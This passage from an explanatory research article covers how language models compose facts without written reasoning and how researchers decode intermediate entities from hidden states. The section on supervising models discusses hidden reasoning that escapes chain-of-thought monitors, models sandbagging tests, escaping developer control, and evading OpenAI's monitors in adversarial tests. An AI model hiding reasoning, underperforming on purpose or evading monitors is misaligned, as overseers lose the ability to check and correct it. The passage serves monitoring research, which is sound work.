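Greenblatt limited guessing through the design of his questions rather than by removing individual cases afterwards. He chose question types with enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time, and he applied the same rule to the intermediate steps. Gemini 3 Pro's results are far above this threshold, but Claude Opus 4's 7% on three-hop questions is only slightly above it, and GPT-4's 3.9% could come from guessing. He also avoided descriptions so common that they work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson, because a question containing one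 is closer to a single-hop question.

Unlike Yang and colleagues, Greenblatt reports the share of all questions that a model gets right, including those where it doesn't know every fact. This makes little difference for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, but some errors by an older model like GPT-4 could come from missing facts. He also didn't search training data for the source and answer of each question. He assumed the combinations were too odd for anyone to have written about them, which seems reasonable for a pairing like rubidium and a French novelist.

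It is less certain that Gemini 3 Pro answered without reasoning. Users can't switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the response and counted an answer as wrong if the service returned any reasoning with it. The model could still have reasoned without the service reporting it. Greenblatt thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that unreported reasoning substantially inflated the results. This is partly because Gemini did badly on four-hop questions, which should be easy for a model that writes out the steps.

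If the results are right, they change how to interpret the low scores on SOCRATES, where GPT-4o composed facts through a year only 5.7% of the time. Many of Greenblatt's questions also require the model to go through a number to a prizewinner. GPT-4 scored 9.7% on Greenblatt's questions, close to GPT-4o's result, but Gemini 3 Pro reached 46% even without filler. Although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison, they suggest that the difficulty with years was largely a weakness of 2024 models.

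The rates also depend on which facts the questions use. On a set of better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's two-hop accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables listing all the facts it might need. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, the model correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. This agrees with Balesni and colleagues' finding that models compose facts more easily when the facts are in the prompt. Models seem to have more trouble recalling successive facts from their weights than following the chain that links them.

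### What filler text adds

Adding filler (the numbers from 1 to 300) nearly doubled Claude Opus 4's two-hop accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop accuracy, even though the filler contains no information about the question. Repeating the question about five times worked similarly well. Both methods add token positions before the answer, but no layers. The extra positions may give the model several chances to recall the same fact, but this can't be confirmed from the accuracy figures alone.

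Filler produces similar gains on other tasks. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 recent models on multiplication, arithmetic and code problems and found improvements of up to 13 percentage points. The best filler varied between models, and some kinds made the results worse. In one multiplication test, filler helped Qwen3-235B even when they blocked the filler positions from receiving any information about the problem. The model can't have used those positions to work on the problem, so a gain from filler isn't always a sign of extra hidden reasoning. They did not test chains of facts, so it is unclear whether this applies to Greenblatt's results.

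### GPT-6 Astra

Greenblatt's figures were soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* then compared it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani wrote 24 questions and asked both models each one at least 20 times, telling them to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers.

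Four of the questions form a series in which each version adds a step at the beginning. The shortest goes from Belgrade to the inventor its airport is named after, from his surname to its number of letters, and from that number to the element with the same atomic number. The second version replaces Belgrade with a description of it as the last national capital down the Danube, the third also replaces the Danube with the longest river through Ulm, and the fourth also replaces Ulm with Albert Einstein's birthplace.

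| Starting point | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Few airports are named after inventors, so a model might guess the right one without working out which city the question is about. But Astra's accuracy fell from 100% to 20% with the extra steps at the beginning, which should have made little difference if it had relied entirely on that guess. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol.

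That is a rough estimate. Asking the same question 20 times shows how consistently a model answers it, but 24 questions is a small sample, and Subramani selected these four as especially instructive. He calls the study unsystematic. The percentages can't be compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 60% because he and Greenblatt used different questions. The difference between Astra and Sol is more convincing, because both models received the same prompts and Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24.

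Astra's design may explain some of this. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as a looped model, which runs layers more than once, although OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited the looping. Subramani suspects looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. He says OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Astra's greater general intelligence.

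### Consequences for supervising models

Models don't always have to write out reasoning that combines several facts. Balesni and colleagues' experiments with two invented facts seem to support the hope that they do, but their other experiments and the later results rule it out. A model that answers directly leaves no steps to read even when it is wrong, so a success rate of 60% doesn't mean that the written reasoning would reveal the other 40%.

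The rates are also a poor measure of how much harmful reasoning a model could hide. Questions about rubidium and Nobel laureates require a model to recall unrelated facts, but a model looking for a flaw in a test may have the relevant facts in its prompt, which makes them much easier to compose. But serious harm would probably take more than a few hops. Subramani guesses that a model would need zero to three hops of hidden reasoning to deliberately underperform on a test, and many more to escape its developer's control.

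One way to anticipate the problem is to estimate from a model's architecture how much sequential computation it can do without writing anything down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed such a measure, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* adapts it so that companies could disclose the figure for their models. Subramani estimates that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet Astra composes far longer chains than you would expect from that difference. This suggests that the figure isn't enough, and that a supervisor would also need to test what a model does with its depth.

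Balesni and colleagues recommend testing supervision directly, by giving a model realistic tasks while a second model monitors its chain of thought. OpenAI has run adversarial tests that instruct a model to evade the monitor. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, models of Astra's class could evade OpenAI's monitors in these tests, although Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, the range of such tasks is growing. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

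## Reading the bridge entity out of hidden states

When a model answers directly, any evidence of the intermediate step has to come from its hidden states, so researchers need a method for turning these vectors into words. An entity is decodable if a stated method recovers it from a hidden state.

Whether a bridge entity can be decoded depends on the method, the layer, the token position and what counts as success. Others can check a claim that specifies all four, such as "The logit lens ranks 'Lennon' among its top ten tokens at the position of 'Imagine' after layer 20." The same prompt might give the opposite result at layer 10, or if "Lennon" had to rank first. Failing to decode John Lennon therefore doesn't show that the model never represented him, and decoding him shows only that the information was recoverable, not that the model used it.

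### The logit lens

The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to a hidden state h(i, ℓ) before the computation is finished:

p(i, ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(i, ℓ)))

Here norm rescales the vector, the output matrix W computes one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To look for John Lennon, a researcher runs the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", saves the hidden state at "Imagine" after each layer, applies the formula to each saved state and notes where "John" or "Lennon" ranks. The method needs no training and very little computation.

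*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes the logit lens as moving a state straight to the last layer. The result is what the model would predict if the layers in between added nothing. This is a reasonable approximation in late layers but a poor one in earlier layers, where the model may represent Lennon in a form that the output matrix can't decode. The lens can also miss Lennon at "Imagine" because the next word is "is", so a state that holds Lennon for later use need not make "Lennon" the most likely next token.

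*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, gives an example from the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", and the bridge entity is the spider. In the lower layers shown, the top tokens are fillers such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, shortly before "eight" at layer 29. This single example shows how late a bridge entity can become visible with this method.

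The logit lens also ranks single tokens, while most names consist of several. "John" could be the start of John Lennon, John Cage or John Legend. "Lennon" is more specific, but a state that prepares the model to say the full name might favour "John" because that token comes first. Researchers have to decide which token to look for, and when a name starts with a fragment like "Mc", a high rank for the first token is weak evidence for any particular name.

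### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels. It learns a vector w and a number b for each entity e, and gives the entity a score:

score(e) = w(e) · h + b(e)

The probe predicts the entity with the highest score. Because the researchers fit the probe's weights to states from a particular layer, the probe can detect information that the model's output layer can't yet decode.

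Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, trained probes on single-hop questions to predict the first token of the answer from the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. They then applied the probes to two-hop questions such as "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?", where the probe should predict the first token of "Justin Bieber". In the running example, the probe should predict "John" from the state at "Imagine", and "John" is as ambiguous here as it is with the logit lens.

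A probe can only choose among the labels it learned. If its training set included Paul McCartney but not John Lennon, it would never return Lennon, and might return McCartney because he is the closest available label. This seriously limits its use for diagnosing failures. If the model confused "Imagine" with another artist's song, the researcher would want to identify that artist, who may not be among the probe's labels.

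A probe can also supply the missing fact. If the training set contains states for "Imagine" with the label "John Lennon", the probe may learn to recognize the song title and return its performer, even if the model never made that connection. Keeping the test songs out of the training set prevents this. Another check is to train a second probe with the performers reassigned at random, so that every prompt about "Imagine" has the same wrong label. If this probe also predicts its assigned labels well on new prompts about the same songs, it must have memorized the pairs, and the first probe may have done the same.

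### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues avoid a fixed list by letting the model describe the hidden state in its own words. For the running example, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save the hidden state at "Imagine" after some layer, say layer 10.
2. Prepare a second prompt that describes several entities and ends with a placeholder. The one that Liu and colleagues use starts with "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", continues with similar entries for Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with "x".
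3. Run the model on this second prompt, but replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue the text, and search the result for "John Lennon" or another of his names.

If the saved state represents Lennon, the model should follow the pattern and write something like "John Lennon was an English musician". Patchscopes can therefore recover a full name, and it needs no training. It also works better than the logit lens on early layers, because the remaining layers of the second run can process the state further. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used it to follow how a model resolves the name "Alexander the Great". At the last token of the name, the descriptions changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. They also compared Patchscopes with probes on 12 tasks of extracting a fact about an entity. Patchscopes did significantly better on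 six and about as well on five others.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra processing in the second run can add information that the saved state didn't contain. If the state represents only the song, the model might still write "Imagine is a song by John Lennon", and the search would find the bridge entity even though the original run never identified the singer. This is a particular problem for failed compositions, because researchers select those cases by checking that the model knows who performed "Imagine".

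One way to reduce this problem is to count only texts that describe Lennon, not those that mention him while describing the song. Another is to repeat the test with a hidden state from "The release year of Imagine is". If Lennon is just as easy to decode there, the result probably reflects general information about the song and not a step towards answering the spouse question.

The success rate also depends on how many texts the researcher generates. If each text has a probability p of naming the entity, and the texts are independent, the probability that at least one of n texts names it is

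1 − (1 − p)^n

Liu and colleagues repeat the procedure three times per question. Doing this for all 32 layers of LLaMA 3 8B gives 96 texts at each position. An entity that appears in only 1% of texts would turn up at least once in about 62% of cases, compared with about 10% with ten texts. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar texts, so the real increase is probably smaller. Even so, the percentage of questions in which Patchscopes found the bridge is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

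### Trained adapters

The model may also misread a state because the inserted vector is too large or too small, and the resulting text can still sound plausible. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, give an example with a vector that corresponds to event-handling code. At one scale, the model described it as a small hill, and at another as a device that detects events. Their solution is to adjust each vector before inserting it:

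f(h) = αh + b

The number α controls the scale, and the vector b shifts every state by the same amount. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, α and b together have 4,097 parameters. The language model's weights stay frozen.

To train the adapter used in their two-hop test, Pepper and colleagues recorded hidden states for prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]", using 49,637 topics from Wikipedia. They subtracted the average state to isolate what was specific to each topic, and paired each result with about 15 to 20 descriptions. Then they inserted f(h) into a prompt that asks for the meaning of the placeholder, and adjusted α and b to make the correct descriptions more likely.

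An adapter this simple has little room to memorize facts. It scales and shifts every state the same way, so it can't learn to turn "Imagine" into "John Lennon" without changing its output for other songs. The shift does affect the output's style. When Pepper and colleagues used it with an empty vector, the model produced generic descriptions like those in the training data.

They tested the method on TwoHopFact, a set of two-hop questions that Yang and colleagues built for their first 2024 paper. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could name the bridge entity and immediately give the right two-hop answer for 5,546 questions, or 12% of the set. They sampled 500 of these, such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", where the bridge entity is Plato. They generated ten descriptions from every layer at every token position and counted a success if any contained one of the bridge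 entity's names.

The method found the bridge entity for 455 of the 500 questions (91.0%) with the trained adapter and for 282 (56.4%) without it. On the 280 questions where both versions succeeded, the bridge entity appeared in 4.26% of the descriptions with the adapter and 0.38% without it.

For a 12-token prompt, ten descriptions from each of 32 layers at each token make 3,840 texts. At these rates, about 164 of them would name the bridge entity with the adapter and 15 without it. We should expect a low average because many of the states can't contain the bridge entity. For example, the model can't know that the author is Plato before it reads "The Republic". A few states might yield his name almost every time while the rest never do, but the 91% figure doesn't show this because it requires only one mention among thousands of texts. With the best single layer, Pepper and colleagues found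 the bridge entity in 73.0% of questions.

They also trained a probe for each layer to predict an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a text. The probe's answer is the entity whose embedding is closest to this prediction. The answer must come from a list, but researchers can add entities to it without retraining the probe. The best single probe found 67.0% of the bridge entities, and all 32 together found 85.6%. The adapter's advantage over well-trained probes is therefore much smaller than its advantage over the untrained method.

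With so many attempts, chance could produce a high score. If the name of a common country appeared at random in one text in 1,000, a search of 3,840 independent texts would find it 98% of the time. The untrained method had the same number of attempts, which makes the improvement more convincing. However, training on Wikipedia topics may make the model mention well-known entities more often. All 500 questions were also answered correctly, so the result doesn't show how often the bridge entity is decodable when composition fails.

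### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to find words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. The lens is based on how a small change to the state at position t after layer ℓ changes the final-layer states at that position and all later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect. Each entry is the amount one number in the final state changes per unit of change in one number of the earlier state.

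For each layer, they average these matrices over 1,000 ordinary text prompts and over pairs of positions:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, ℓ), for t′ ≥ t

They then apply the averaged matrix before the output layer:

p(t, ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(t, ℓ)))

Without J(ℓ), this would be the logit lens. The matrix approximates what the remaining layers usually do to a state, so it can convert an earlier representation into a form the output layer can decode. Because J(ℓ) also includes effects on later positions, "Lennon" can rank highly at "Imagine" even though the next word is "is".

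The averaging matters because the effect of a state depends on the question. A representation of Lennon makes the model more likely to say "Yoko Ono" in the spouse question, but would make "Liverpool" more likely in a question about his birthplace. Averaging across many unrelated texts should largely cancel out these specific effects and leave the general tendency to say "Lennon".

The tuned lens, an older method, also learns a translation for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate step and show the answer. This makes it less useful than the plain logit lens for two-hop questions.

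On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *J-Space* applied the Jacobian lens to the Gemma prompt about the same animal. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top token in layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar. Gurnee and colleagues report that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, but less reliably, especially in earlier layers.

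They also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which requires the intermediate results 21 and 42 before the answer, 49. All three numbers begin to rise in the ranking at about the same depth, roughly a third of the way through the network. They reach first place in the correct order, with 21 at about 71% of the network's depth, 42 roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 in the final layers. Whether the numbers seem to appear together or one after another therefore depends on whether a researcher counts any clear rise in rank as success or requires first place.

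The Jacobian lens still ranks single tokens, so it handles multi-token names such as John Lennon poorly, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. The concept may also appear in another language, so a search for only the expected spelling could miss it. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the intermediate layers showed the English word "big" alongside the Chinese one.

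The lens doesn't show some of the information a model uses. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to continue 11 passages with regular line breaks, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. The model broke the lines at about the right place, but the lens showed almost no numbers. Numbers appeared when they asked the model for the character count. A bridge entity that the lens doesn't show could likewise be present in a form that the model isn't ready to put into words.

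### Ruling out false readings

Finding "John Lennon" in the output is only informative if the same procedure would rarely find him by accident. To test this, the researcher can decode the state at "Thriller" from "The spouse of the performer of Thriller is", using the same method, layers and number of attempts, and search the output for John Lennon. Repeating this across the dataset, always with states from questions that have a different bridge entity, gives the false-positive rate.

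If the bridge entity appears in 70% of the original cases and 20% of the shuffled ones, some of the 70% are probably accidental. Let s be the share of cases in which the state leads to the bridge entity, and suppose chance hits occur in 20% of the remaining cases. Then 0.70 = s + (1 − s) × 0.20, which gives s = 62.5%.

A second control searches the texts from the Imagine question for unrelated entities of the same type, such as David Bowie. If his name appears nearly as often as Lennon's, the state may contain little more than "famous British musician". Shuffled states from songs in other genres would not reveal this.

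A language model may write "United States" in many contexts, but it is much less likely to name an obscure composer by accident. Averaging results for common and obscure bridge entities can therefore make decoding look more reliable than it is for the obscure ones. Reporting results and false-positive rates separately for each type would avoid this.

Liu and colleagues noticed the problem with common answers in their Patchscopes results. Texts from early layers were often random but could still mention a country or city that happened to be correct. They tried to remove such texts by measuring how similar each one was to the original question. A global filter discarded the least similar texts across the whole dataset, while a local filter did so for each question. They also tried discarding all texts from the earliest layers.

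Most versions of these filters barely changed the overall pattern. It shifted noticeably only when the filters discarded 90% of the texts by similarity. For two-hop questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at the last token of the source's name at layer 4.61 on average, and the global version of this strict filter moved that average to 6.34. The exact layer at which an entity is found to become decodable therefore depends on the filtering.

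Similarity to the question is an imperfect test of whether a reading is genuine. A text saying that "Imagine" is a song by John Lennon closely resembles a question about the song's performer, so it would probably pass even if the second run supplied his name. A random text about the United States could also pass if the question is about someone's citizenship. Liu and colleagues report no results for shuffled states or unrelated entities, so it is unclear how many readings still pass by accident.

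Gurnee and colleagues ran a more informative control for the Jacobian lens. They told models to think about something, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence, and counted a success if the target word ranked first at any layer and position. This happened often with the instruction, but the rate was close to zero without it, so searching many layers and positions did not produce the result by itself.

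### Comparing the decoded entity with the model's explanation

A supervisor could use these methods to check whether a model's account of its reasoning matches its hidden states. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) had models answer a two-hop question and then explain the answer. A second model extracted the bridge entity from the explanation. The researchers then used Patchscopes to describe hidden states from the original question, and called the explanation faithful if the entity appeared in at least one description.

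Bhan and colleagues tested three Gemma 2 models and one Mistral model on questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset. When the models answered correctly, their explanations named the right bridge entity in 58 to 78% of cases, but Patchscopes found it in only 48 to 65%. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models often reached the answer by another route, such as a shortcut. Patchscopes may also have missed bridge entities that were present. Pepper and colleagues raised their success rate from 56.4% to 91.0% by improving the decoder, without changing the model or the questions. The two studies used different models and searched different numbers of states, so a better decoder might not help as much in Bhan and colleagues' setup.

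Hong and colleagues used questions from TwoHopFact to compare hidden states with a chain of thought written before the answer. They checked whether the text named the correct bridge entity and whether a probe detected it at the last token of the source's name, either in the question or in the first written step. Their alignment score averages how well the text and the probe agree on cases with and without the bridge entity, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

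| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and text both give the correct bridge | 12.2% | 11.1% | 16.4% |
| Probe gives the correct bridge, text does not | 17.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Text names a bridge that the probe does not detect | 32.0% | 42.9% | 54.3% |
| Neither gives the correct bridge | 38.4% | 45.9% | 29.3% |
| Alignment score | 0.467 | 0.511 | 0.448 |

The last of the four groups also includes cases where the text names the same wrong entity that the probe detects. In the most common disagreement, the text names a bridge entity that the probe doesn't detect. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that the model didn't recall the entity internally and reached the answer through a shortcut.

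This conclusion goes too far. To write "Justin Bieber" in its first step, the model must have retrieved or guessed his name somewhere, possibly at a position the probe didn't cover. Once the name is in the text, the model can also use it to find his mother, which would be a genuine two-step answer. The probes were 83 to 91% accurate on held-out data across Hong and colleagues' three kinds of task, so they were informative but made errors. The score also depends on the decoder. With the tuned lens instead of the probe, Qwen's score fell from 0.511 to 0.390, while Llama's rose from 0.467 to 0.513.

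These errors matter more when developers use the comparison for training. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on responses where the text and the probe agreed, which raised Gemma's score from 0.448 to 0.689. They also tried a training method that rewards both agreement and correct answers. The largest change in Qwen's responses was in 21% of the test cases, where the text had named a bridge entity that the probe didn't detect and no longer named it after training. Hong and colleagues interpret this as more honest reporting, but that depends on the probe being right. Whenever the probe missed an entity that the model had retrieved, the training rewarded the model for leaving a real step out of its explanation.

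## The order in which hops are resolved across layers

The depth explanation assumes that a model resolves the two hops of a question in a fixed order. In the running example, the model would first identify "the performer of Imagine" as John Lennon in the early layers at the first-hop position. Attention in the middle layers would then carry information about him to the last position, where Yoko Ono would appear in later layers. This account would be wrong if the target entity regularly appeared before the model had represented the bridge entity anywhere.

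### Two-hop questions in six models

Biran and colleagues tested the account with Patchscopes. They took the state from each layer, inserted it into every layer of the second prompt and generated three texts for each insertion. They recorded the first source layer for which any text named the entity. The table shows their results for questions that the models answered correctly.

| | Layers in the model | Bridge found at first-hop position | Mean first layer | Target found at last position | Mean first layer |
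|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears before the target on average. The difference ranges from 3.6 layers in LLaMA 3 70B, which is small for a model with 80 layers, to 9.2 in LLaMA 2 13B.

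LLaMA 3 8B answered 379 of the tested questions correctly. Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the first-hop position for about 174 of them, first at layer 8.9 on average, and the target at the last position for about 280, first at layer 13.5 on average. The two averages therefore cover different sets of questions, with between 75 and 174 questions in both. The 4.6-layer gap is good evidence that the bridge entity generally appears earlier, but it doesn't establish in how many individual questions it does.

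Accidental hits are less of a problem here than the number of attempts suggests. For LLaMA 3 8B, the procedure produces 96 texts per source layer and 3,072 per position. If one text in 1,000 named the bridge entity by chance, independently of the others, about 95% of questions would have a hit. Only 46% do, so the chance rate must be much lower for most questions, though it could still be high for a few very common entities.

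The bridge entity can also be decoded at the last position in 34 to 75% of correct cases. If the model moved a recognizable "John Lennon" there and then looked up his wife, Lennon should appear at that position before Ono. But in LLaMA 2 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and LLaMA 3 70B, the target appears first on average (in LLaMA 3 8B, at layer 13.5, compared with 14.3 for the bridge). This is consistent with the sequential account, because the bridge entity had already appeared at the first-hop position. However, it suggests that the information reaching the last position often isn't in a form that Patchscopes can read as the bridge entity's name.

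To find out when information moves, Biran and colleagues used attention knockout, which blocked attention from the last position to the first-hop position in a window of seven layers. If the model then answered incorrectly, they concluded that the window had carried information needed for the answer. They also counted information as having arrived if Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity at the last position, or if an attention or MLP update there had the bridge entity as its top token. At least one of these three signs appeared in 78 to 97% of correct cases. In LLaMA 3 8B, the first sign appeared at layer 10.15 on average, between the average layers for the bridge entity (8.9) and the target (13.5). They don't report how often knockout alone had an effect.

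Knockout can't show that the information is about the bridge entity, because blocking attention to "Imagine" also cuts off everything else the model knows about the song. *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, using separate question sets for latent reasoning and shortcuts. A question counted as latent reasoning if masked prompts revealed no shortcut and the model named the bridge entity in its chain of thought. In both sets, blocking attention to the source entity lowered the answer's probability by 40 to 50% at the peak, so a model that uses a shortcut also depends on this connection.

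The hidden states at the end of the source's name did differ between the two sets. With the logit lens, the bridge entity rose almost to the top of the vocabulary ranking in the middle layers and then fell back for latent-reasoning questions, but it did not rise this way for shortcut questions. This supports the first stage of the sequential account with a different decoding method. However, Yang, Sun and colleagues found that the target also rises at this position, to an average rank of about 980, so the model seems to retrieve some information about the answer before any computation at the last position.

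Biran and colleagues also asked which sublayers produce the answer. They converted each sublayer's update at the last position into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and checked whether the model's answer came first. Among correctly answered questions, it came first in at least one MLP update for 18 to 69%, depending on the model, and in at least one attention update for 10 to 29%. The MLP share was higher in every model. For single facts, Geva and colleagues had found that attention usually extracts the answer from the subject's position. A larger role for MLPs would make sense if the model performs a second look-up at the last position instead of copying an answer already available elsewhere. The evidence is limited for LLaMA 3 8B, though, because at least 72% of its correct answers never ranked first in any update.

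### Models trained on chains of up to four hops

The sequential order is much clearer in small models trained to chain facts. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The larger of their two datasets has 500 people, divided into five levels, and 20 relations that each link a person to someone on the next level. The models saw all the individual facts and some of the possible multi-hop questions, and had to answer the rest without writing out any steps.

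Yao and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of a model that had learned to answer four-hop questions. The probes could identify every entity in the chain at the last position, but their accuracy was low at the other positions after the source's name. They then replaced the state at the last position with one from a question whose chain differed in only one entity. Changing the first bridge entity had the largest effect in layer 1 and little effect in higher layers. Changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities mattered in higher layers. The model therefore performs the look-ups one after another, all at the last position. Biran and colleagues found the same order but a different position for the first look-up.

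This ability required a lot of training. The table shows how many questions of each length the model needed to reach at least 80% accuracy on the larger dataset. The share of all possible questions is calculated from the dataset's size. The last column comes from a separate test on the smaller dataset, which has 250 people and ten relations.

| Hops | Training questions | Share of all possible questions | Layers needed for 95% accuracy |
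|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 3 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 4 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 5 |

The model's accuracy jumped from 6.3% with one million four-hop questions to 100% with two million. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops, although they tried only a few dataset sizes and only one for two-hop questions. The number of possible combinations of relations seems to be the main cause of this growth. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough. Teaching shorter chains first also reduced the requirement for four hops, from two million questions to 100,000. Larger models, with up to 770 million parameters, still needed far more data for longer chains.

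The depth requirement grew more slowly, by about one layer per hop. A two-layer model got only 31% of two-hop questions right, and a four-layer model got 83% of four-hop questions right. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L for k hops:

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d the size of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the source entity doesn't affect where the model attends, and the bound holds for some sets of relations but not all. For the paper's 12-layer model (d = 768, H = 12) at 16 bits, the denominator is about 1.18 million, so the theorem requires only at least one layer for four hops. The theorem shows that depth must eventually grow with the chain if p, d and H stay fixed, but it can't explain why these models needed three, four and five layers.

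Other models trained on artificial facts show a similar order. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the logit lens to a model trained on two-hop questions. After layer 5, at the position of the second relation, the relation becomes less probable and the target more probable, as if the second look-up had begun. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) finds that when looped models process chains of 20 hops, entities further along the chain become decodable in later passes through the layers. The length of chain that the model can answer correctly grows in much the same steps.

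These experiments show that a transformer can learn to resolve hops in order. They are weaker evidence about ordinary language models, which didn't train on millions of questions built from one small set of relations and can often find an answer in other ways.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu and colleagues looked for the same order in GPT-J and LLaMA 3 8B. They applied Patchscopes to the MQuAKE questions in each model's Correct group, at the last token of the source's name and at the last token of the question. For questions with more than one bridge entity, the table gives the first.

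| | First bridge, end of source's name | Target, last position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two-hop | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, three-hop | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, four-hop | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, two-hop | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, three-hop | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, four-hop | 5.61 | 4.24 |

The two-hop averages agree with the sequential account, but the four-hop averages for LLaMA 3 8B don't. There, the final answer is decodable at layer 4.24 and the first bridge entity only at layer 5.61, a pattern Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. If the model first represents the bridge entity in layer 5 or 6, it can't have used that representation to find an answer in layer 4. At the last position, the whole chain appears in reverse, with the final answer at layer 4.24, the third bridge at 6.08, the second at 13.18 and the first at 19.43.

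The inversion is less general than its name suggests, since in this comparison it occurs in only one of the six rows, and never in GPT-J. It is slightly more common if the comparison includes later bridge entities. On three-hop questions in LLaMA 3 8B, the target appears at layer 4.64, before the second bridge, which first appears at layer 7.41 at the end of the source's name. In GPT-J, the corresponding layers are nearly the same, at 5.05 and 5.24.

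Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with what they call a probabilistic recall-and-extract account. In the early layers, MLPs retrieve many entities associated with the text so far, including some from later in the chain. This happens at the source's name and again at later tokens, where more context is available. By the end of the Imagine question, the words "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" might lead the MLPs to retrieve Yoko Ono even if the model hasn't identified John Lennon. Attention in deeper layers then selects an answer from these candidates.

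They describe the answer's probability as a sum over possible routes π:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(π | question) × P(answer | π, question)

One route goes through the bridge entities in order, and another recalls the answer directly. The sequential account is the special case in which the first route dominates. Direct recall differs from an ordinary shortcut mainly in that it may only make the right answer somewhat more likely, without determining it. Liu and colleagues compare this to an intuition.

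### Could the decoding method produce the inversion?

Averaging over different questions could create an inversion that no single question has. Suppose Patchscopes decodes the target only in a few easy questions, where everything appears early, and the bridge entity mostly in harder ones. The target's average layer would then be lower even if the bridge entity came first every time. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues compared the two entities within each question for LLaMA 3 8B, using only questions where both were decodable.

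| | Questions compared | Target in an earlier layer | Target no later than the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
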